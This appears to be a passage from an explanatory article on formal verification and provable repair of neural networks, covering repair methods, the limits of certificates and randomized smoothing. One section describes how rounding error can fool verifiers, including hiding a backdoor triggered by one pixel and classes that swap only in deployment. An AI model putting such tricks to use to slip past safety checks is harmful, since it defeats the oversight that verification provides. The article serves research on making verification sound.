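The SqueezeNet guarantee covers only the 752 photographs, of which the original network classified 18.6% correctly. Two of the ten layers provably had no suitable repair, and the attempt to repair another timed out. Ordinary fine-tuning, which continues training on the faulty inputs, also corrected every photograph but lowered accuracy by at least 13 percentage points.

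On the digits, the proof covers every strength of fog along the 100 lines. The repair raised accuracy on other foggy images from 19.5% to 62.4%. With well-chosen settings, fine-tuning reached 79.5% in under two seconds and lost 3.2 points on clean images, but it gave no guarantee for the lines. With other settings it lost over 30 points or failed altogether. So a repair with a proof does not necessarily work best on inputs outside the specification.

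Property 8 of ACAS Xu covers a five-dimensional region, but the available method for finding linear pieces worked only in one or two dimensions on networks of this size. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore repaired the network on ten randomly chosen two-dimensional slices. The repair removed 5,176 of 5,466 other known violations, but the network still violates property 8 at the remaining 290.

The property also accepts either of two advisories, which a linear program can't express directly. At each key point, Sotoudeh and Thakur required whichever of the two had scored higher in the original network. The proof covers a whole linear piece only if all its corners have the same required advisory, because otherwise a third advisory could still be chosen somewhere between them.

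The PRDNN paper compares its 21 seconds with the several days that Goldberger and colleagues spent on the same network, but the tasks were different. Goldberger and colleagues tried to prove the property on the full five-dimensional region, and their loop got stuck in verification, not in finding new weights. The successful PRDNN repair also changed the last layer, as theirs had. No ReLU follows that layer, so separating the two copies makes no difference there. In this case, PRDNN's contribution was using key points to cover whole slices.

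### Adding a local patch

Changing the weights in any layer can affect the network's output on inputs far from the faulty one. REASSURE (Fu and Li, 2021, *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*) keeps all the original weights and adds a small patch network, whose output is zero almost everywhere outside the linear piece $A$ that contains the faulty input. The method computes a linear correction $p$ that makes the network satisfy the specification on all of $A$, using a linear program to minimize the largest value of $p$ on $A$.

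In their example, the output must stay between 0 and 2 on the unit square. On one linear piece it equals $3x_1 + x_2 - 1$, which reaches 3 at the corner $(1, 1)$. Subtracting a third of the output brings this piece back between 0 and 2, and no correction could be smaller at that corner. (The correction printed in the paper, $-\frac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2)$, satisfies the upper limit but gives an output of −0.3 at $(0.2, 0.4)$, below the lower limit.)

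To confine the correction, REASSURE builds a support network $g$ that equals 1 on the piece and falls to 0 just outside it. The patch is

$$h(x) = \max(0,\, p + Kg - K) - \max(0,\, -p + Kg - K),$$

where $K$ is at least as large as $|p|$ anywhere in the input space. Where $g = 1$, this equals $p$. Where $g = 0$, both terms are zero and the original output is unchanged. The patch consists of ReLUs, so the repaired network is still a continuous ReLU network, unlike PRDNN's.

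The output has to change quickly between the patched piece and its surroundings. A parameter $\gamma$ sets how steeply $g$ falls. Fu and Li prove that for a large enough $\gamma$, the patch has no effect on linear pieces that don't touch $A$, and it doesn't make a correct neighbour incorrect. They leave how large $\gamma$ must be to future work, so one would still have to check that the neighbours are safe for a particular value.

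The REASSURE paper compares its method with PRDNN on HorizontalCAS, using a network with three inputs and about 3,000 weights. The specification requires the network to output "strong right" when an intruder is near and approaching from the left, and 87 of the network's linear pieces violated it. To look for side effects, the paper also checks 79 linear pieces that already satisfied the mirror-image specification, for intruders on the right.

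| Pieces repaired | Method | Accuracy (originally 97.9%) | Correct pieces broken | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | REASSURE | 98.1% | 0% | 1.2 seconds |
| 20 | PRDNN | 83.1% | 8% | 6.0 seconds |
| 87 | REASSURE | 97.8% | 0% | 2.5 seconds |
| 87 | PRDNN | 85.6% | 0% | 26.0 seconds |

REASSURE and PRDNN both repaired every piece they were given. REASSURE had much smaller side effects, but its network grew more. Each patch added 66 weights on average, so 87 patches add about 5,700, nearly twice as many as the original network has. PRDNN adds one copy of the network, however many pieces it repairs.

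Patches this local also correct very little beyond the inputs one already knows about. On an MNIST network with 98.0% test accuracy, Fu and Li repaired 10, 20, 50 and 100 misclassified images from the test set, which raised accuracy to 98.1%, 98.2%, 98.5% and 99.0%. The test set has 10,000 images, so these are the gains one would expect if the patches corrected only the listed images. The proof covers infinitely many inputs around each image, but a linear piece in 784 dimensions may contain no other digit that anyone would write. Locality helped on the watermark task, where REASSURE removed all 100 watermarks and kept the original accuracy of 96.8%.

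Patches for large images would need too many weights, so Fu and Li attached the patch near the end of the network when they repaired AlexNet, an image classifier with about 60 million weights. They repaired 50 misclassified photographs, and accuracy fell from 83.1% to 81.3%, compared with 68.9% after repair with PRDNN. A patch in a late layer is local only in terms of that layer's values, so it may also change the labels of images that look quite different but have similar values there.

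### Keeping the original architecture

Extra copies and patches are awkward if other software or hardware is built for the original network. APRNN, the tool presented by Tao, Nawas and colleagues in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2023), changes only the existing weights. It accepts single points or V-polytopes, which are convex regions described by their corners. Its guarantee covers every point in such a region.

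In an ordinary network, checking the corners of a region is enough if each neuron is in the same state at all of them. Each neuron then stays in that state throughout the region, so the network is linear there. Otherwise, correcting the corners may leave points between them wrong. In the small network, checking the corners works for the box where $x_1$ lies between 0.5 and 1 and $x_2$ between −0.5 and 0.5, because both neurons are on or exactly at zero at its four corners. It doesn't work for the full square, where different corners have different neurons on.

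Tao and colleagues found that, on MNIST, ImageNet and ACAS Xu networks, APRNN was faster than PRDNN and REASSURE, handled larger problems, and corrected more inputs outside the specification. APRNN still has to list the corners of each region it repairs, so it is limited to regions with few corners, which rules out a box around an MNIST image.

### Relaxed bounds with adjustable weights

Convex relaxations avoid listing corners, but their bounds are computed for particular weights and are no longer valid once a repair changes those weights. Tao and Thakur (2024), in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, write the output bounds as functions of the new weights. A linear program can then find weights for which the bounds prove the property. Their tool, PREPARED, edited image classifiers for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet and versions of BERT, a transformer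 used here to classify the sentiment of text. The edits aimed for local robustness, so the proofs cover regions around inputs as well as the inputs themselves. They report that PREPARED was more efficient and effective than earlier editing methods, including on benchmarks from the verification competition.

In *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) have a simpler solution. Their method, ProF, finishes changing the earlier layers, then computes bounds on the last hidden layer and changes only the last layer. The bounds stay valid because nothing before the last layer changes after they are computed. ProF repairs a network whose answer depends on a protected attribute such as gender, race or age. For each of 100 chosen people, the repaired network must give the same answer for that person and everyone who differs from them only in that attribute.

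The first stage uses gradient descent to narrow the bounds on the last hidden layer. This makes the last layer's inputs more alike for similar people, but it doesn't guarantee equal answers. In the second stage, a mixed-integer program finds the smallest change to the last layer for which the bounds prove that the answers are equal. The program's integer variables represent which of the two possible answers each group gets.

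Their worked example is almost the same as the small network. Its hidden neurons are $\max(0, x_1 + 6x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_1 - 6x_2)$. Each has an output weight of −0.1, and the output has a constant of 1. The protected attribute $x_1$ ranges from 0 to 8, and $x_2$ ranges from −1 to 1. The output should never be negative, but it falls to −0.6. The bounds determine how much the output weights must change.

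| Enclosure of the hidden values | Largest sum of the two neurons | Smallest total change to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 28 | 0.129 |
| Linear bounds | 19.6 | 0.098 |
| Exact | 16 | 0.075 |

The linear bounds recover part of the relation between the two neurons, so they require a smaller repair than the box does, but a larger one than the exact values would. In the experiments, repairs with linear bounds also kept higher accuracy than repairs with boxes. This result supports Yang and colleagues' claim about excessive repair more directly than their own comparison with ART does, because the two repairs here differ mainly in the enclosure.

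ProF's developers tested it on four datasets about income, credit, bank marketing and reoffending. With one protected attribute at a time, the repair reduced the share of the 100 chosen people who had a similar person with a different answer from an average of 9.2% to zero. In the full datasets, which the proof doesn't cover, the share fell from 10.6% to 0.4%. Accuracy dropped by an average of 2.3 percentage points, and a repair took about 18 seconds.

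Some of these proofs cover very little. If only gender may change and the data record two genders, each group has two members, and one could check both directly. Bounds matter more when several attributes vary together or when a second quantity may change slightly. In one such test, which also allowed weekly working hours to differ by one, Ma and colleagues again removed every violation among the 100 groups.

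So far, repair guarantees for larger transformers also cover only finite sets of inputs. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, by Nawas, Tao and Thakur, presents PRoViT, which keeps the architecture and guarantees the correct label for every image in a chosen repair set. The guarantee doesn't extend to a slightly brighter copy of one of those images.

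## What do the guarantees assume, and do the assumptions hold?

A loose relaxation never certifies a false property, so its certificates are as valid as those from an exact method. However, it can fail to certify properties that are true, and it makes repairs larger than necessary. Exact methods avoid both problems, but they share every other assumption with Wong and Kolter's method and DiffAI.

| Shared assumption | How it can fail |
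|---|---|
| The property captures what matters | A slightly rotated image lies outside the box of allowed changes |
| Inputs stay inside the region | New inputs can lie far from every certified one |
| The certified weights are the ones in use | Later training or compression changes them |
| The verifier supports every layer | Researchers verify a simplified network instead |
| The network computes with real numbers | Computers round after every operation |
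| The verifier works correctly | A bug produces a proof for an unsafe network |

The assumption about weights is easy to break. Fine-tuning a network, or storing its weights with fewer bits, creates a different network that needs its own proof. Someone who can only query a model can't apply any of these methods to it.

Kaulen and colleagues' report on the 2025 verification competition describes benchmarks that use simplified networks. One comes from a database index in which one network chooses which other network to use next. Verifiers don't handle such a switch well, so the benchmark's designers trained a single larger network instead. Another replaces the main part of YOLOv2, an object detector, with a much smaller network.

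### Changes that the specification leaves out

Wong and Kolter point out that a limit on the change to each pixel covers only some of the attacks that matter. They mention specially made glasses that fooled face recognition software, and simple rotations and shifts that fooled image classifiers. Shifting a white digit by one pixel turns some pixels along its edge from black to nearly white, a change of almost 1, which is far outside a box with a radius of 0.1. Kwiatkowska and Zhang add an example in which cars misread a traffic sign after someone altered the digit 3 on it.

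Wong and Kolter expect sets of realistic changes to be highly non-convex, which makes them poorly suited to methods that start from a convex input region. For instance, averaging an image of a digit with a rotated copy gives two overlaid digits rather than one digit rotated half as far.

One solution is to find the range of each pixel over all allowed movements and certify the resulting box. The competition's MetaRoom benchmark does this for a camera moving through a room, but the movements are tiny, such as 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. Another benchmark puts a generative model that produces slanted versions of a digit in front of a digit classifier, and the verifier checks the two networks together. The proof covers every image the generative model can produce, which helps only if the model imitates real distortions well.

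### Inputs that nobody has certified

A robustness certificate covers the box around one input. Kwiatkowska and Zhang call this local robustness, as opposed to global robustness, which concerns the whole input space. No classifier that uses more than one label can be robust around every possible input, because the label changes somewhere on any path between two inputs with different labels, and inputs on either side of that change can be as close together as we like.

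Certified accuracy is therefore only an estimate of how often a new input will get a certificate. With 10,000 test images, a figure of 35.84% has a sampling error of about 0.9 percentage points, assuming the new images come from the same source as the test images. Certified accuracy could be much lower on images from a different camera, and the certificates for the test images would not rule this out.

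For controllers with few inputs, the region can cover every state the system is supposed to reach. The cersyve competition benchmark, for example, has nine control tasks with two to six state variables, and the verifier must prove the property throughout a bounded state space.

### Safe controllers in unsafe systems

A network can satisfy its certified property and still fail to prevent a collision. Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 30 metres per second and can brake at 6 metres per second squared, so it needs 75 metres to stop. Its network provably brakes as hard as possible whenever an obstacle is within 50 metres. If the car starts braking only at 50 metres, the network satisfies the property, but the car hits the obstacle at 17 metres per second. Property 3 of ACAS Xu has the same limitation. It forbids "clear of conflict" when two aircraft are less than a second apart,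 but proving it doesn't show that the advice the network gives instead will prevent a collision.

Proving that requires a model of the car or aircraft as well as the network, because the network's output changes the state of the system and the new state becomes the network's next input. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe an annual comparison of tools for this closed-loop problem. The 2026 comparison included four tools and 12 benchmarks.

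One benchmark is a cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons. The car in front starts 79 to 100 metres ahead and suddenly slows down, and the tool must prove that the gap stays large enough for the next five seconds. The controller acts every tenth of a second, so the analysis passes a set of states through the network 50 times. Any extra states that the approximation adds in one pass carry over into the next, so the error can grow over time as well as from layer to layer.

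A closed-loop proof also adds assumptions. VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu in the same comparison, advises the pilot once a second, so the model has to include the pilot. After a "clear of conflict" advisory, the simulated pilot can only accelerate up or down at an eighth of gravity, or not accelerate vertically at all. One of the four tools, immrax, can't represent a controller that acts at fixed intervals, so for each benchmark it analyses a slightly different system in which the network reacts continuously.

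### Rounding in the network and the verifier

Computers usually store numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of digits, about 16 in double precision. Every operation rounds its result, so the order of operations can change the answer. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a computer evaluates $(10^{20} + 2020) - 10^{20}$ as 0 but $(10^{20} - 10^{20}) + 2020$ as 2020.

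A verifier usually proves a property of the network as defined on real numbers, but the network in use rounds at every step, and the verifier's own calculations may contain rounding errors too. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for images on which these errors make a proof false. They used MIPVerify, Tjeng and colleagues' complete verifier, and small networks trained on PGD attacks.

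They started with an image that the verifier had proved robust and darkened it until making it another ten-millionth darker would have made the proof fail. Then they used the verifier to find the point in the allowed box where the right class had the smallest lead. They made tiny random changes to that point, keeping any that reduced the lead further, until rounding errors made the network give the wrong answer. They tried this on 32 images from each dataset, with five ways of computing the convolutional layers in PyTorch.

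| Computation | MNIST images broken, of 32 | CIFAR-10 images broken, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |

In 82 of 320 cases, researchers found an image that the network got wrong even though MIPVerify had proved that no such image existed. The Winograd algorithm, which is fast but rounds less accurately, was the easiest to exploit. The same weights can therefore be safe at a given input with one piece of software and unsafe with another.

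Jia and Rinard deliberately searched for borderline images, so their results don't mean that a quarter of ordinary certificates are false. But an attacker could do the same search. Jia and Rinard also proved that borderline images exist for any continuous network that is robust at some input and doesn't give every input the same label.

Loose bounds were an advantage here because a relaxation can complete a proof only when there is some slack, and that slack usually absorbs the rounding error. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones.

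### Networks designed to fool a verifier

An attacker who can choose the weights can exploit rounding error much more. Jia and Rinard built a network whose last hidden neuron should never switch on, because the largest input it can receive is exactly zero. CROWN proved the network robust. When the network runs, however, rounding can push the neuron slightly above zero, and this is enough to change the label because the competing class has a fixed score of only $10^{-7}$. The attack worked on all five implementations of the network's computation. An attacker can make the tiny scores look normal by multiplying them by ten million.

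Zombori and colleagues fooled MIPVerify with a neuron that computes $\omega - \omega + 1$, where $\omega$ is a weight of at least $2^{54}$. When the network runs, it subtracts first and gets 1. The solver inside the verifier may add 1 first, lose it to rounding and get 0, which hides a region of inputs with a different label. The verifier missed this region in all 8,500 versions of the network they tested, with each of three solvers.

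Such large weights look suspicious, but they are easy to disguise. Spreading $2^{54}$ over 50 layers takes weights of only about 2.1 in each layer. The disguised networks still made all three solvers return wrong results in more than 90% of cases at this value of $\omega$, and in all cases at larger values.

The same trick can hide a backdoor in an ordinary digit classifier. Zombori and colleagues used the top left pixel, which is always black in MNIST, as a trigger. Any brightness above 0.05 switches on whatever behaviour the attacker wants. At a perturbation radius of 0.1, the box around every test image contains the trigger, so no image is robust, yet the verifier gives the same results as for the clean network.

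Adding tiny random changes to the weights defeats this attack because the two huge weights no longer cancel, but Zombori and colleagues expect other numerical attacks to be possible. Researchers have since built classifiers that behave properly in full precision and swap their two classes only in one deployment environment. Even verifiers that handle their own rounding correctly miss the swap, because their proofs cover the full-precision network and not the computation that runs in deployment.

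### How to make certificates cover rounding

A verifier can account for floating-point errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, as DeepZ does. PyRAT also accounts for these errors. Jia and Rinard warn that such an analysis depends on how the network performs its calculations. Switching to the Winograd algorithm or a lower-precision number format can invalidate the guarantee, so they want verifiers to specify which implementations their results cover.

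The implementation is hard to specify exactly. *TAO* (2025) notes that deployed systems can add the same numbers in different orders from one run to the next, depending on how the work is scheduled and which operations the software merges. Forcing a fixed order makes results reproducible but slows the system down and takes considerable engineering.

Computing with exact fractions would avoid rounding errors, but the verifier, its solver and the running network would all have to use them, and Jia and Rinard knew of no deep learning library that does. They also reject verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, because nobody has shown that the error of an unsound verifier stays that small.

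Coarser numbers are another option. Suppose every neuron value is a multiple of $s_0$ and every weight is a multiple of $s_1$. Every exact sum of their products is then a multiple of $s_0 s_1$. If the rounding error is never larger than $E$, and

$$s_0 s_1 > 2E,$$

then rounding the result to the nearest multiple of $s_0 s_1$ recovers the exact value. Networks whose weights and neuron values are limited to −1 and 1 take this idea to the extreme, although verifiers struggled with the competition's traffic-sign networks, which are largely of this type. Research on the problem continues, for example in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026).

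### Wrong answers from verifiers

The number of ACAS Xu networks reported as unsafe depends on numerical details. Yang and colleagues count 35, whereas some other papers count 36. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to rounding, but at most one count can be right for the networks as mathematically defined.

The 2025 competition's organizers ran into the same problem when they checked counterexamples. Some inputs violated a property on one machine but not on another. They therefore scored the results twice, once exactly and once accepting counterexamples that missed a violation by up to a millionth. The table shows each tool's wrong answers on the regular benchmarks, including claims of a violation without a valid counterexample.

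| Tool | Exact check | With tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |

SobolBox relies on sampling and doesn't claim to be sound, so its errors are expected. For the other tools, every additional error in the second column is a claimed proof that conflicts with a newly accepted counterexample. Some of those proofs may be correct, because an input that narrowly misses a violation doesn't refute a proof. These additional errors are few, but each is a verdict that depends on a margin of a millionth.

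A clean record doesn't prove that a verifier is correct either. The organizers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they catch a false proof only if some tool finds a counterexample. SoundnessBench addresses this with networks that all contain violations hidden where a PGD attack has trouble finding them, so a verifier that claims a proof there probably has a bug.

### Proofs that another program can check

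Users can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that no counterexample exists is much harder to check, and until recently they had to trust the verifier. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) recommends that verifiers output proofs that a small, separate program can check, so that users need to trust only the checker. Different groups can also write their own checkers, some favouring precision and others speed.

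Branch and bound needed three cases to prove a limit of 2.5 for the small network. A written proof would list those cases and, for each one, the inequalities to add up. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover everything and that the sums are right. It can use exact fractions, and its check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the proof.

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, can produce proofs of this general kind, structured as a tree of cases. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes the first formally certified checker for neural network proofs. But few other verifiers produce proofs, and the competition's organizers treat requiring them as a long-term goal.

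The main obstacle is the amount of computing resources required. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025), the proofs take up a lot of memory, and a verifier must switch off any optimization its proof format doesn't support. The number of cases can also grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes unnecessary steps from completed proofs. Its best algorithm made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average and cut checking time by 30% to 88%.

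Elboher and colleagues propose merging similar neurons to get a smaller network whose possible outputs include all those of the original. One part of the proof shows that the property holds for the smaller network, and the other shows that this network over-approximates the original. They had not yet measured how much this saves.

Researchers can also verify parts of the verifier directly. In *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) proved that the partitioning component of the tool VERAPAK, which divides the input region into pieces, always finishes and has a correct structure. The proof doesn't cover the routines that analyse the pieces, which users can swap for others.

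Even a checked proof about the network in real arithmetic does not guarantee how the network behaves when it runs in floating-point arithmetic.

### Transformers and language models

Most deployed AI models are too large for any of the methods described so far, and many are transformers. A transformer multiplies pairs of values that both depend on the input, and such products are harder to enclose than a ReLU. Suppose two such values each range from −1 to 1. When both are 0, their product is 0, but the tightest convex enclosure allows anything from −1 to 1. For a ReLU with the same input range, the tightest convex enclosure is off by at most 0.5.

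The transformers in the verification competition are therefore tiny. The two image classifiers in the 2025 benchmark have two and three layers, with about 70,000 weights each, and their clean accuracies on CIFAR-10 are roughly 60% and 62%. Their designers also replaced the usual normalization layers with batch normalization. Even with input changes of at most 1/255, α,β-CROWN left more than a third of the problems for these networks unresolved. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion weights, more than two million times as many as each of these transformers and over a thousand times as many as VGG-16, the largest network in the competition.

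Certificates for language usually cover only part of the system. In the safeNLP benchmark, the language model Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small classifier then decides, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. Variants of each sentence are made by changing letters and words and by having another language model paraphrase it. The verifier must prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box that contains the resulting lists of numbers.

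The competition's leading tools do this easily, but the proof covers only the small classifier, not Sentence-BERT, so a paraphrase that nobody generated could fall outside the box. Tao and Thakur's provable edits of BERT went further, but that model only classified text.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can certify much larger networks because its guarantee is only probabilistic. It adds random noise to an input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier that this procedure defines, not to the original network.

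In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter, one of the authors of the 2018 dual method, proved a tight guarantee for noise from a normal distribution. Suppose the network gives the answer "cat" with probability $p > 1/2$ when every input value receives noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The smoothed classifier's answer then stays "cat" for every change smaller than

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

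where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values.

The proof bounds how quickly the probability of "cat" can fall as the input moves. Among all regions with the same starting probability $p$, the fall is fastest when the "cat" region is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement. After a movement of length $d$, the probability is then $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - d/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $d$ is less than the radius $r$. With $p = 0.99$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, $r$ is about 0.58.

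The calculation uses only the network's outputs, not its weights or the number and type of its layers. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of the ImageNet test images they tried at a radius of 0.5, using a full-size classifier. Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for such a network, so they estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. More noise allows a larger radius but makes images harder to recognize, and each prediction requires many runs of the network.

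Their radius also isn't comparable with the radii used for boxes. A Euclidean distance of 0.5 lets an attacker alter one pixel substantially. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture, each value can change by only about 0.0013, a third of one step in a colour channel.
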